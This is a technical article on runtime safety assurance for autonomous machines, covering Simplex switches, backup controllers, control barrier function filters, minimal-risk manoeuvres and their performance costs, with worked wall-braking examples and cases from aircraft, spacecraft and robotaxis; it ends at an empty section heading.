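This method cannot help if the backup would fail from the new state. In 2025 Maderbacher and colleagues added a repair step, which searches for a short sequence of commands that leads back into the region where the backup is proved safe. In their example, a quantity x must stay between −3 and 8, and the system has so far proved the backup safe only from −1 to 2. When the primary controller tries to move x to 4, the system finds that the backup would bring x back down, and extends the region to 4. At 6 the backup would let x rise past 8, so the system adds two "down" commands to the backup for that state.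 A further repair extends the region to 8.

The racing car's initial backup could only stop the car near the centre line when it was already pointing along the road. The system built the rest through repairs. Simulating ten laps took 4 hours for the Spielberg track in Austria and 18 hours for Silverstone in England, so the researchers recommend making repairs in a simulator before deployment. The modelled car is also much simpler than a real one, since it is a single point that can change speed instantly and has only 36 possible headings. The results show that the proven region can adapt to a particular primary controller, but not that the proofs would hold for a real car at racing speed.

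### Giving control back

After the backup takes over, an unlatched monitor returns control as soon as the primary controller's command passes the test again. A latched monitor keeps the backup in charge until the machine meets a separate release condition.

Without a latch, control can switch back and forth repeatedly, as the wall example shows. Suppose the monitor checks ten times per second and the primary controller always commands full acceleration. The backup takes over at 1.3 seconds and brakes until 2.4 seconds, when the vehicle is 8 centimetres from the wall and moving at 0.2 metres per second. One more cycle of acceleration would now be safe, so the monitor returns control to the primary, then takes it away again a tenth of a second later. From 2.8 seconds onwards, the vehicle rocks back and forth within the last centimetre, repeatedly accelerating towards the wall for two cycles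 and then away from it for two.

Engineers call this chattering. Hobbs and colleagues warn that it can wear out actuators, interrupt other equipment and make the ride unpleasant, although the safety proof still holds because it allows a switch in every cycle. Chattering also keeps the machine at the edge of the safe set, where a small model error matters most. The Graz group saw similar behaviour in a simulation of two connected water tanks. The primary controller kept the inflow constantly high, so once the tanks were nearly full, control switched rapidly between it and the backup.

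A common remedy is hysteresis, which uses a stricter threshold for returning control than for taking it away. For example, the monitor might engage the backup when h falls to 0.1 and release it only when h has risen to 0.5. The backup must be able to reach the release threshold. In the wall example, full braking does not increase h, so the monitor would never return control if the backup only stopped the vehicle. The backup could reach the threshold by reversing away from the wall.

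Jäger and colleagues return control to the primary controller once the robot is inside the small ellipsoid at the centre of its recoverable region. Requiring the robot to go further in, to 90 or 80 per cent of the ellipsoid's limit on V, made no consistent difference. The ellipsoid already lay well inside the boundary at which the backup takes over, so the gap provided enough hysteresis.

Control can also return to the primary controller after a fixed time under the backup or when a human operator decides. The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a course clear of the ground. Some systems require a computer reset under human supervision before the primary controller can resume. Others never return control during the task, and Hobbs and colleagues call the backups in these systems reversionary controllers. A reversionary controller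 has to be able to finish the task, whereas a backup that returns control only has to get the machine out of danger.

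## What makes a backup controller trustworthy?

A backup controller is trustworthy if engineers can show that it will keep the machine safe from every state in which the monitor might call on it. The monitor hands over near the last moment at which recovery is possible, so there is usually no time to try anything else if the backup fails. Engineers have to show that the backup:

- asks the actuators only for what they can deliver;
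- is available whenever the monitor calls on it;
- keeps the machine inside the safe set that the monitor relies on;
- brings the machine to a backup set, where it can stay indefinitely.

### From actuator limits to a complete proof

In the wall example, a vehicle 2 metres from the wall and moving at 2 metres per second can stop just in time if it brakes at 1 metre per second squared. If a wet road allows only 0.8, it hits the wall at about 0.9 metres per second. Software can reduce any command to what the actuators allow, as Hobbs and colleagues describe, but the reduced command may be too weak to keep the machine safe. The proof therefore has to use the real machine's limits, including its fuel. In one of their spacecraft examples, the remaining fuel is part of the state, and running out violates the safety requirement.

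A backup controller may be unavailable because its program crashes or runs late, or because engineers have deliberately blocked it in certain situations. The F-16's ground collision avoidance system must not start its recovery during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. Each of these exceptions can prevent harm, but the system gives no protection while it applies.

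*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) defines a backup controller by the remaining requirements. Once the machine is in the backup set, the controller must keep it there. The controller must also be able to bring the machine into the set from every state immediately around it, within a fixed time and without breaking a constraint. Without this second requirement, a gust could push a hovering drone out of its backup set with no guarantee that the controller could bring it back.

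*Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) proves these points for a flying vehicle whose physical parameters are known only within a range. The proof covers pitch, horizontal motion and altitude in turn. For altitude, the vertical speed is never negative in the backup set, so the vehicle cannot lose height. The proof also shows that the commands stay within the input limits and that every state in the backup set satisfies the safety requirements, whatever the true parameters are within the range.

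### Standstill, loiter circles and parking orbits

Large safe sets are hard to find, but engineers can often identify a small one from what they know about the vehicle. For example, a car can stop, and a multicopter can stop and hover. *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones* (2022) uses hovering as the backup set to keep a fast drone inside a geofence, a virtual boundary around its permitted airspace. Hovering is safe indefinitely only in a model that ignores the battery, since a real drone also has to land before its battery runs out.

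A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so its usual backup set is a loiter circle. In *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (2025), the backup controller flies a coordinated turn at constant height, and the backup set contains all the circles whose centres are far enough from the geofence. At 50 metres per second and a bank angle of 30 degrees, the turning radius is about 440 metres, and doubling the speed quadruples it. An aircraft in a narrow valley may therefore not have room to circle.

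A spacecraft near another one can use a passive orbit, which needs no thrust. Let x be its height above the target's orbit, y its distance ahead of the target along that orbit, and n the rate at which the target circles the Earth, in radians per second. The equations for a coasting spacecraft in *Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) imply that y changes by

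−3·(2n·x₀ + v₀)·t

over a time t, apart from a regular oscillation. Here x₀ is the initial height and v₀ the initial speed in the y direction. The drift disappears if v₀ = −2n·x₀. With a matching condition on the vertical speed, the spacecraft then follows a closed ellipse around the target, twice as long as it is wide. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) calls these ellipses "parking orbits", because a spacecraft with a fault can remain on one without using fuel.

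The condition on v₀ must hold exactly, so this backup set is infinitely thin. Hobbs and colleagues use n = 0.001027, or one orbit in about 102 minutes. At that rate, an error of one centimetre per second in v₀ moves the ellipse by about 184 metres per orbit. An ellipse that initially clears the target by 500 metres at its narrowest point could cross it within half a day. Hobbs and colleagues therefore recommend a backup controller that steers the machine back towards such a set, or a larger safe region around it.

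### When there is no simple safe state

*Fast, Safe, and Propellant-Efficient Spacecraft Planning under Clohessy-Wiltshire-Hill Dynamics* (2016) calls a state safe only if, under the worst conditions and failures, the vehicle can still reach states where it can remain indefinitely. Its planner keeps an escape to a higher or lower circular orbit available from every point on the approach. *A Comparative Study of MINLP and MPVC Formulations* (2025) notes that a spacecraft visiting a space station must at first be passively safe, meaning that it would miss the station even if all its thrusters failed. In the final phase of the approach, such a path often does not exist, so the spacecraft has to avoid the station with whichever thrusters still work. The guarantee then covers only a limited number of thruster failures.

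Engineers sometimes settle for safety over a limited time. The spacecraft inspection study checks that a coasting spacecraft would avoid a collision for 500 seconds, about a twelfth of the orbit above. The study acknowledges that guaranteeing safety for all time would require checking an infinite period.

In unfamiliar surroundings, a place that looks safe to a robot may turn out to be in the path of something its sensors have not yet detected. *Policy Library CBF* (Kim, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes a backup policy, which leads to a known backup set, from a fallback policy, which only has to satisfy the constraints for the next few seconds. The system simulates several fallback policies in parallel to test whether they satisfy the constraints. It repeats the test as new sensor data arrive, but passing one test does not guarantee that any policy will pass the next.

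### Black-Box Simplex: checking the plan instead of the planner

Even when a backup set exists, the best controller for reaching it may be too complex to verify. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove the need to verify it. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, meaning machines under software control.) Their backup controller writes out a complete sequence of commands, and the monitor checks that sequence. In each control cycle:

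1. The primary controller proposes a command.
2. The backup controller builds a sequence that begins with this command and continues with a recovery.
3. The monitor predicts where the sequence would take the machine, assuming that the last command repeats for ever.
4. If the machine would stay safe throughout, the monitor stores the new sequence in place of the old one. Otherwise it keeps the old one.
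5. The machine carries out the first command of the stored sequence, and the monitor deletes that command unless it is the only one left.

In the wall example, the vehicle starts at rest 1.75 metres from the wall, and the primary controller always accelerates. After 1.2 seconds, the monitor accepts a sequence of one cycle of acceleration, 13 cycles of full braking and a final command of zero acceleration. The vehicle carries out the first command. Suppose the backup program then crashes. The monitor receives no new sequence, so it uses the 13 braking commands it has stored, and the vehicle stops 6 centimetres from the wall.

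The safety proof is by induction over cycles. Suppose the monitor holds a sequence of commands that will keep the machine safe forever from its current state. The monitor replaces this sequence only with another that will also keep the machine safe forever. After the machine carries out the first command, the remaining commands will keep it safe forever from its new state, so the assumption holds again for the next cycle. The proof requires the monitor and its model of the machine to be correct, but it doesn't require either controller to be.

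The system also needs one safe sequence to start with. Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues argue in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS*, an extended version of the work, that this is much easier to supply than a controller that can recover from every state the primary might reach. For a robot at rest, the sequence can be "do not move".

A monitor that rejected every new sequence would also be safe, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second result about performance. The primary controller keeps full control if its commands always leave some way to recover, the backup finds a safe sequence whenever one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe sequence. An unreliable backup therefore reduces performance but not safety.

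A stored sequence is a fixed list of commands, so unlike an ordinary backup controller, it cannot correct for wind or wheel slip while the machine follows it. The monitor therefore has to allow for every disturbance in advance.

### Robots crossing a circle, and F-16s doing the same

Mehmood and colleagues first simulated robots that start around a circle and have to swap sides. Both controllers plan by numerical optimisation, which may return a poor answer, and the team made them less reliable by cutting the number of search steps. The robots had to stay at least 1.7 units apart. With seven robots, the backup produced a plan in the eleventh cycle in which paths crossed. The monitor rejected it, and all the robots followed the stored sequence safely out of the circle. With 12 robots, the monitor rejected ten plans, but every robot reached its target and no two came closer than 1.724 units.

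That 12-robot run seems to have been lucky. Sheikhi and colleagues later repeated each test 20 times. On average, only about 8 per cent of the robots reached their targets in groups of 12, and none did in groups of 13 or more. A conflict between two robots made the whole group switch to the backup, which sent all of them outwards, and then the cycle began again. Sheikhi and colleagues therefore let the monitor switch robots to their stored commands one at a time until the combined plan was safe. The success rate rose to 99 per cent for 12 robots, 94 per cent for 13 and 59 per cent for 16.

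The test for lasting safety in these simulations has a gap. The monitor checks that the robots' straight-line paths do not cross after the last command, and Mehmood and colleagues conclude that the robots will never collide. But suppose two robots travel in the same direction on parallel paths 1 unit apart, with the faster one starting 5 units behind. It will pass within 1 unit of the other, well under the required 1.7, although their paths never cross. This is less likely in the experiment, where the robots were spreading out from a circle, but it shows how much the proof depends on a correct monitor.

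The second study used a detailed simulation of F-16s flying towards the centre of a circle at 807 feet per second. The backup was a set of neural networks trained to imitate ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers had mostly analysed ACAS Xu for two aircraft at a time, so using it for larger groups was a good way to test an unreliable backup. The monitor required the aircraft to stay at least 1,500 feet apart.

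| Number of aircraft | Closest approach, networks alone | Closest approach, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

With four aircraft, the networks were safe on their own but turned the aircraft much further off course than necessary. The test for lasting safety is also sounder here. A plan passes if it ends with the aircraft nearly level and every pair moving apart for several seconds. This works because two aircraft that are moving apart will keep doing so if they fly straight at constant speed.

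Simulation speed is a problem for large groups of aircraft. On a laptop, the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, and the system chose new commands every two seconds. One processor simulating 15 aircraft in turn could therefore look only about seven seconds ahead between commands. Crossing the circle takes nearly two minutes, so real use would need faster or parallel computing.

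### When hazards call for different backups

A machine may have several backups for the same hazard. The US Air Force's automatic air collision avoidance system, Auto ACAS, considers nine manoeuvres. Hobbs and colleagues describe a common rule for such systems, which is to wait until only one manoeuvre would still work and then use it. Kim, Okamoto and colleagues instead choose the fallback policy that leaves the widest range of safe commands.

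Backup controllers for different hazards are hard to combine, because proving that each one avoids its own hazard does not prove that the aircraft can avoid them all. Suppose an aircraft can avoid a hill by turning right and a no-fly zone by turning left. It is in the safe set of each backup, but neither turn avoids both hazards.

An integrated design deals with this by testing every manoeuvre against all the hazards together. Auto ICAS combines Auto ACAS with the F-16's ground collision avoidance system, so it can discard any manoeuvre that would avoid another aircraft by flying into the ground. Hobbs and colleagues expect this approach to produce better decisions, but to cost much more and take much longer to develop. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) cited a Defense Department projection that, across two types of fighter, the system would prevent the loss of eight pilots and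 18 aircraft by 2040 and save $2.2 billion. However, AFRL said that one technical gap still had to be closed before the system could be fielded.

NASA's modular Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture (EVAA) has separate monitors for terrain, other aircraft, geofences and forced landings, and a central component called the Moral Compass selects which one gets control. Hook and Skoog, in *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, argue that several simple monitors are more robust than one complex monitor and easier to verify. Engineers can also add a new monitor without rebuilding the others. But the selection rule becomes critical to safety.

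Accounts of how EVAA prioritizes hazards differ slightly. Hobbs and colleagues compare it to a pilot who deals with the most critical violation before moving on to the next. NASA's *Resilient Autonomy Project Develops EVAA Software* explains that EVAA gives control to the task with the highest consequence, ranking people above property and property above the mission. The most serious hazard may not be the most urgent. For example, if an aircraft were five seconds from a geofence and ten seconds from a hillside, under a rule based on consequences it would avoid the hillside first. EVAA may even sacrifice an unpiloted aircraft to avoid a piloted one.

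A system that handles one hazard at a time can break a less important limit that an integrated system would have stayed within. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, the aircraft avoids the ground first and crosses the geofence as a result. Whether that is acceptable depends on what is on the other side of the geofence.

The evidence for EVAA comes mainly from simulators, because the pandemic prevented the team from completing its flight tests. NASA reports that the system avoided mid-air collisions at a rate well above the standards then under consideration for small drones. The defence company Shield AI has since flown a related design. Logan (2025), in *Resilient Shield*, describes a November 2025 test in which an aircraft was caught between traffic on its right and terrain, and avoided both with a climbing left turn. The test did not show what happens when no single manoeuvre can avoid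 both hazards.

### Minimal-risk manoeuvres on the road

Automated vehicles have a form of backup called a minimal-risk manoeuvre, in which the vehicle brings itself to a state of acceptably low risk when it cannot continue its trip. The 2021 edition of SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, describes the end point as a stable, stopped condition. At Levels 4 and 5 the vehicle must be able to reach this condition without human help, but at Level 3 the system may rely on a person to take over.

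ISO 23793-1, published in 2024, covers two basic forms of the minimal risk manoeuvre, a straight stop and a stop within the lane. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, sets more detailed requirements. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the car must begin the manoeuvre, normally at least ten seconds after the request. It must switch on its hazard lights and aim to slow down at no more than 4 metres per second squared. From 130 kilometres per hour, a stop at that rate takes about nine seconds and 163 metres.

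These rules treat standstill as the backup set. But a stopped car is safe only if it stops in a safe place, and moving it to a better place has its own risks. Two events in San Francisco illustrate both risks.

On 2 October 2023 a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was underneath. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' suspension order, it travelled about 20 feet and reached 7 miles per hour. The engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, which triggered its programmed response of leaving the traffic lane. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that they would stay where they were after such a crash.

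The robotaxi had already stopped when its minimal-risk manoeuvre made it move again. Pulling over may be the right response to a minor collision, but it is safe only if the vehicle has confirmed that nobody is in the way. A proof that the manoeuvre stayed within the limits of the brakes and steering would not have helped, because the vehicle's model of its surroundings did not include the person underneath it.

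On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and some of Waymo's robotaxis stopped in the streets. Waymo said that its vehicles treat dark signals as four-way stops but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to proceed. The vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests came in at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting vehicles added to the congestion.

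Here the vehicles did stay still, but in a junction that blocks other traffic, possibly including emergency vehicles. They were waiting for human help, which could serve only a few vehicles at a time, and the power cut made many of them need it at once. Engineers would not find this fault by testing one vehicle at a time, so the requirement that a backup be "available whenever called" has to cover the whole fleet. Waymo responded by giving its vehicles more information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively.

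## Should the safety layer replace a command or adjust it?

Replacing the command suits machines that have a simple manoeuvre engineers can prove safe, especially if easy certification matters more than a smooth ride. Adjusting the command gives gentler corrections, but it takes more mathematics to set up and requires a calculation to succeed in every control cycle. A layer that adjusts commands usually still needs a backup controller for cycles when it finds no safe adjustment.

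A Simplex switch has only two commands to choose from. In the wall example, the vehicle brakes fully even if the primary controller commands only slightly too much acceleration. The alternative, which Hobbs and colleagues call active set invariance filtering, selects from all the commands the actuators can deliver and sends the safe one closest to the primary controller's command.

### Finding the nearest safe command

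In each cycle the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

choose u in U to minimise ‖u − u_p‖², subject to ḣ(x, u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0.

Here u_p is the primary controller's command, and U is the set of commands the actuators can deliver. The term ‖u − u_p‖² is the squared difference between the command sent, u, and u_p. The function h is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary, and ḣ(x, u) is the rate at which h changes under the command u.

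The function α, which is zero when h is zero and rises with h, limits how fast h may fall. Deep inside the safe set, α(h) is large, so the condition rarely rules out any commands. On the boundary, α(h) is zero, so h may not fall at all and the machine cannot leave the set.

For many machines, ḣ is the sum of a part that depends only on the state and a part proportional to u. The condition is then linear in u, and the problem is a quadratic program, which standard software solves quickly.

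At every safe state, at least one command in U must satisfy the condition. Otherwise the machine could reach a state where the filter has nothing safe to send. A function h that passes this test is a control barrier function. In the wall example h = −2·x1 − x2², and for an approaching vehicle

ḣ = −2·x2·(1 + u).

Full braking, u = −1, makes this zero, so it satisfies the condition at every safe state. If a wet road limits braking to 0.8, the same h fails the condition. At 2 metres from the wall and 2 metres per second, h is zero, and the hardest available braking still lets it fall by 0.8 per second. The distance to the wall would not work as h either, because its rate of change, −x2, does not contain u, so the filter could not influence it.

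### The same vehicle under a switch and a filter

Suppose the vehicle is 1 metre from the wall and approaching at 1 metre per second, so that h = 1, and the primary controller requests full acceleration. The condition becomes −2(1 + u) + α(1) ≥ 0, or

u ≤ α(1)/2 − 1.

With α(h) = h, the filter permits an acceleration of at most −0.5, so it turns full acceleration into moderate braking. With α(h) = 5h, the limit is 1.5, which is above the vehicle's maximum, so the filter passes the request unchanged. A Simplex monitor that predicts a tenth of a second ahead also accepts the request, because the vehicle would then be 0.895 metres from the wall, moving at 1.1 metres per second, and would need only 0.605 metres to stop.

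In the table, the vehicle starts at rest 1.75 metres from the wall, and its primary controller always requests full acceleration. The Simplex monitor checks ten times per second, while the filters adjust the command continuously.

| Safety layer | First intervention | Hardest braking (m/s²) | Time to come within 8 cm of the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex switch | 1.3 s | 1 | 2.4 s |
| Filter with α(h) = h | 0.66 s | 0.45 | 3.5 s |
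| Filter with α(h) = 5h | 1.14 s | 0.99 | 2.3 s |

The filter with α(h) = h never brakes half as hard as the switch, but the vehicle arrives about a second later. With α(h) = 5h, the filter eventually brakes almost as hard as the Simplex backup. Choosing α can therefore matter as much as choosing between a switch and a filter.

### What "minimally invasive" means

Engineers often call these filters "minimally invasive". Hobbs and colleagues use the term to mean that the command sent is as close to the requested one as the barrier constraints allow. But the constraints may rule out harmless commands. At 1 metre from the wall, the vehicle needed only half a metre to stop. The filter with α(h) = h still changed the command by 1.5, while the Simplex switch left it unchanged.

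The term also applies only to the present moment, and a small change now can lead to larger ones later. Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, simulated a drone flying past two spherical obstacles and added up the squared corrections over each flight. They compared an ordinary barrier filter with two that take later corrections into account:

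- The ordinary filter's total averaged 200.5 over 100 starting conditions, and it took 0.3 milliseconds per step.
- A filter that optimised 15 steps ahead cut the total by 58 per cent, but took 25 milliseconds per step.
- Their own filter used a neural network to estimate how much correction each state would require later. It cut the total by about 50 per cent and took 3.3 milliseconds per step.

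In one flight, the primary controller's first command satisfied the barrier condition, so the ordinary filter did not change it. The learned filter made a small correction immediately, and the total for the flight fell from 218 to 94. The barrier condition still applied, so a bad estimate from the network could waste effort but could not make the modelled drone unsafe. The obstacles were in the same places during training and testing, so the experiment does not show how well the network would work in new surroundings.

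### Filters that simulate a backup or plan ahead

A suitable h for a large safe set is hard to find. Engineers can instead build the barrier constraints from a simulated backup path. In each cycle the filter does the following:

1. It simulates the backup controller from the present state to the backup set.
2. It calculates how a small change in the present state would shift each later point on that path.
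3. It applies a barrier condition to points along the path, and another to the endpoint so that the path still ends in the backup set.
4. It sends the command nearest to the request that satisfies all these conditions.

The backup controller determines the limits but does not normally drive the machine. In the wall example, a vehicle 1 metre away and moving at 1 metre per second would stop half a metre short of the wall under full braking. Full acceleration would move that stopping point towards the wall at 2 metres per second. If α limits how fast this margin can shrink to 0.5 metres per second, the filter again permits a command of at most −0.5.

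The second step requires derivatives, so the backup's control law has to be smooth. The simulation also has to be long enough. *Safety on the Fly* (2024) used a Segway model to test a related filter that relies on a simulated path of limited length. With a five-second simulation, the filter overestimated the safe set and allowed unsafe motion, while a ten-second simulation gave a much closer estimate.

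A switch can leave the primary controller alone more often than a filter does. In their review of backup-based filters, Kim and colleagues simulated a robot in a hallway with a moving obstacle. A barrier filter built from a backup path left the primary controller's command unchanged 29 per cent of the time. Model predictive shielding, a Simplex-style switch that simulates the same backup, left it unchanged 55 per cent of the time and used about an eighth of the computing time.

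A third method, called gatekeeper, left the command unchanged 88 per cent of the time. It tests whether the primary controller could safely continue for several seconds and hand over to the backup later, even if an earlier handover would fail. This requires simulating the primary controller as well as the backup, whereas a one-cycle check needs only the primary controller's next command.

A predictive safety filter plans a new path to safety in every cycle instead of following a fixed backup law. *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) presents one for controllers that learn by trial and error. The filter looks for a sequence of commands that keeps the machine within every constraint and brings it to a known safe set, with the first command as close as possible to the one the controller requested. The machine carries out that first command, and the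 filter plans again.

If no full-length plan exists, the filter looks for a shorter one. If the model is accurate, it will find one because the rest of the previous plan still works, as in Black-Box Simplex. Once the machine reaches the known safe set, a controller designed for that set can take over. For uncertain models, Wabersich and Zeilinger tighten the constraints so that the real machine stays safe with a chosen probability.

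*Shield-Loco* (2026) combines a switch's yes-or-no test with this kind of planning. It simulates a legged robot's next footholds and searches for different ones only if it predicts a violation.

### Four designs on one test

Hobbs and colleagues compared switching and filtering on the wall example, testing each method once with a safe set computed in advance and once with a simulated backup. The vehicle again started at rest, 1.75 metres from the wall, and all four designs ran ten times per second.

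| Design | What engineers have to supply | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Switch, set computed in advance | Safe set and backup controller | Jumps from full acceleration to full braking |
| Switch, simulated backup | Backup controller and backup set | Almost identical to the other switch |
| Filter, set computed in advance | Safe set and α | More gradual and slightly more cautious |
| Filter, simulated backup | Smooth backup controller, backup set and α | Similar to the other filter |

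The method of identifying safe states changed what engineers had to design but made little difference to the motion. The motion was similar partly because the wall example has an exact formula for its safe set, so simulating the backup cannot enlarge that set, although it does for the mass on a spring.

### When the program has no solution

The filter with a set computed in advance is the only one of the four that can work without a backup controller. Hobbs and colleagues still recommend having one in case the program has no solution, which can happen if a disturbance pushes the machine out of the safe set or if two constraints conflict. For example, avoiding the wall might require a command of at most −0.5, while avoiding a car close behind requires at least −0.3.

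Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, propose a different remedy for predictive filters. They add a second optimisation problem that allows but penalises constraint violations, so it always has a solution. That solution steers the machine back towards states where the original problem can be solved.

A late or inaccurate solution can be as bad as none. Jäger and colleagues point out that if a machine's motion does not depend linearly on the command, the filter may have to solve a harder kind of problem, whose computing time is difficult to bound. *Safe Control of Feedback-Interconnected Systems via Singular Perturbations* (2026) tested an approximate solver on a simple system that had to stay between 0 and 10. An exact solution always kept the system in that range, but the approximate solver did so only if it ran fast enough relative to the system.

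This objection is weaker for simple filters, which may not need a solver. For the approaching vehicle, the filter outputs the smaller of the request and α(h)/(2·x2) − 1, as long as the vehicle can brake fully. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* gives a closed-form solution for filters built from backup paths.

### What happens between two updates

The barrier condition assumes that the filter can correct the command at every instant, but a digital controller holds each command until the next cycle. Suppose the vehicle is at rest 5 millimetres from the wall. At zero speed, ḣ is zero whatever the command, so the filter permits full acceleration toward the wall. If the controller holds that command for a tenth of a second, the vehicle reaches the wall at 0.1 metres per second, whereas a Simplex probe step would have rejected the command.

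Engineers can avoid this by applying the condition to the predicted next state:

h(next) ≥ (1 − γ)·h(now), with γ greater than 0 and at most 1.

Autenrieb and colleagues use γ = 0.2, so h can lose at most a fifth of its value per step. With γ = 1, the condition accepts exactly the commands that pass a Simplex probe step using the same safe set, but the filter can still choose the nearest of them. However, the condition may no longer be linear in u. In the wall example it contains u², so the problem is no longer an ordinary quadratic program.

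### Smooth corrections or a simpler safety case

The main argument for adjusting commands is smoothness. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that filters eliminate the chattering that switches can cause. *Safe Navigation under Uncertain Obstacle Dynamics using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) supports this under certain conditions, including that the primary controller's commands do not jump. But *Perception-Limited Smooth Safety Filtering* (2025) notes that standard filters still change the command sharply when a constraint becomes active.

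Chatter is a weak reason to prefer Simplex to a filter, since a switch without hysteresis also chatters, and each switch can change the command from one extreme to the other. Jäger and colleagues do count it as a reason, arguing that filters chatter too because small fluctuations near the boundary can turn a constraint on and off repeatedly.

A better argument against filters is that they can produce motion nobody designed. Suppose a robot is heading straight for a goal behind a round pillar. The nearest safe command to "forward" may be "stop", so the robot waits in front of the pillar indefinitely. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) explains that a filter can create several such resting points, some of which attract the machine. According to *Stability Analysis in Multi-Constraint Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (2026), researchers have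 also found filters that cause endless oscillation or make the state grow without limit. *Stability Margins of CBF-QP Safety Filters* (2026) adds that a delay can affect stability while the filter is correcting commands.

A Simplex backup is easier to analyse than a filter that adjusts commands, because engineers can study the system's whole path to the backup set before deployment. Its monitor runs only a yes-or-no test, which needs no derivatives and often no solver. Hobbs and colleagues therefore see Simplex as a near-term route to certification. The first edition of ASTM F3269 was based on Simplex, while the second also allowed other filters.

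The better choice depends largely on how much harm an abrupt intervention would do. A sudden full correction may be acceptable in an aircraft about to hit the ground, but not in an exoskeleton worn on a person's legs. Among the applications Hobbs and colleagues list, the fighter's ground collision avoidance system uses a switch, while the exoskeletons use filters.

### Blending the two controllers

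Another way to make a switch less abrupt is to mix the two commands, giving the backup more weight as the machine approaches the boundary. But mixing two sensible commands can be dangerous. If the primary controller steers left around an obstacle and the backup steers right, an equal mixture drives the machine straight into it. Jäger and colleagues warn that the controllers can cancel each other out in this way, and that blended designs are hard to certify.

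*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoSafe, a system that combines blending with a Simplex switch. Sha, who developed the original Simplex, co-wrote the paper. AutoSafe is for controllers that keep learning during operation. When an ordinary switch overrides such a controller, the machine's motion no longer depends on the controller's command, so the controller learns little about how to avoid the next intervention.

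AutoSafe sends (1 − λ) times the learned command plus λ times the backup's command, where

λ = (e^(p(1 − m)) − 1)/(e^p − 1).

The safety margin m falls from 1 well inside the safe set to 0 at the boundary. The backup's weight, λ, depends on m and on a parameter p that the system learns during training. Halfway to the boundary, λ is 0.27 if p is 2, but less than 0.01 if p is 10. At the boundary λ is 1, so the backup takes over completely.

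Cao and colleagues tested AutoSafe on four simulated tasks, with five training runs for each, and recorded no safety violations. On the quadrotor task, a Simplex switch averaged 50 violations and a barrier filter averaged 877. On the four-legged robot task, the switch averaged 0.2 and the barrier filter about 17,500. AutoSafe also ran on a real cart and pole, updating its commands 50 times per second on a small embedded computer.

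A valid control barrier function with an accurate model would have prevented the filter's violations, and a correct Simplex design would have prevented those of the switch. The results therefore show that both methods are hard to set up for complex robots, not that blending is inherently safer. AutoSafe's safety guarantee comes from switching fully to the backup at the boundary, because blended commands have not been proven to keep the machine safe.

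## How much performance does the safety layer cost?

A safety layer may barely affect performance or may prevent the machine from completing its mission, depending mainly on how capable the backup controller is and how often the primary controller comes close to the boundary of the safe set. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) simulated five tasks with ground vehicles and aircraft. The primary controller was in control 6 to 89 per cent of the time, depending on the task and the switching rule. A safety layer can also improve performance by preventing crashes that would end the task.

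### Where the loss comes from

The monitor reduces performance partly by rejecting harmless commands. In the wall example, a vehicle 2 metres from the wall can stop in time if it is travelling at no more than 2 metres per second. Every allowance the designers make lowers the maximum speed the monitor accepts at that distance.

| What the monitor allows for | Highest accepted speed (m/s) |
|---|---|
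| Nothing (the viability kernel) | 2.00 |
| A disturbance of up to 0.1 m/s² | 1.90 |
| A delay of 0.1 seconds | 1.80 |
| A gentle backup that brakes at 0.5 m/s² | 1.41 |
| All three | 1.12 |

Each allowance is reasonable, but together they cut the accepted speed by 44 per cent. Slow computation has the same effect as any other delay. In Miller and colleagues' simulated aircraft task, a monitor that calculated all reachable states took almost 0.2 seconds per decision. With a 0.19-second delay and no other allowances, the wall monitor could accept only 1.64 metres per second.

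Even a perfectly calculated recoverable region leaves some performance loss, because the region depends on what the backup controller can do. Miller and colleagues give an example with two safe states. The primary controller can move back and forth between them forever, but the backup would fail from one of them, so a correct Simplex monitor never lets the primary controller make its first move. Kim and colleagues call this problem "safety evaluation on backup". One remedy, used in gatekeeper, is to simulate the primary controller as well. Kim and colleagues do this by adding it to their library of fallback policies, so the filter can leave the primary controller's command unchanged even when every other policy in the library would be more restrictive.

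The rest of the performance loss comes after the takeover, when the backup does the task slowly or not at all. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer, 2020) studies a six-rotor drone whose backup turns off the rotors and opens a parachute. A needless takeover ends the flight, whereas a car whose backup brakes for a second and then returns control loses very little.

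### What the usual measures miss

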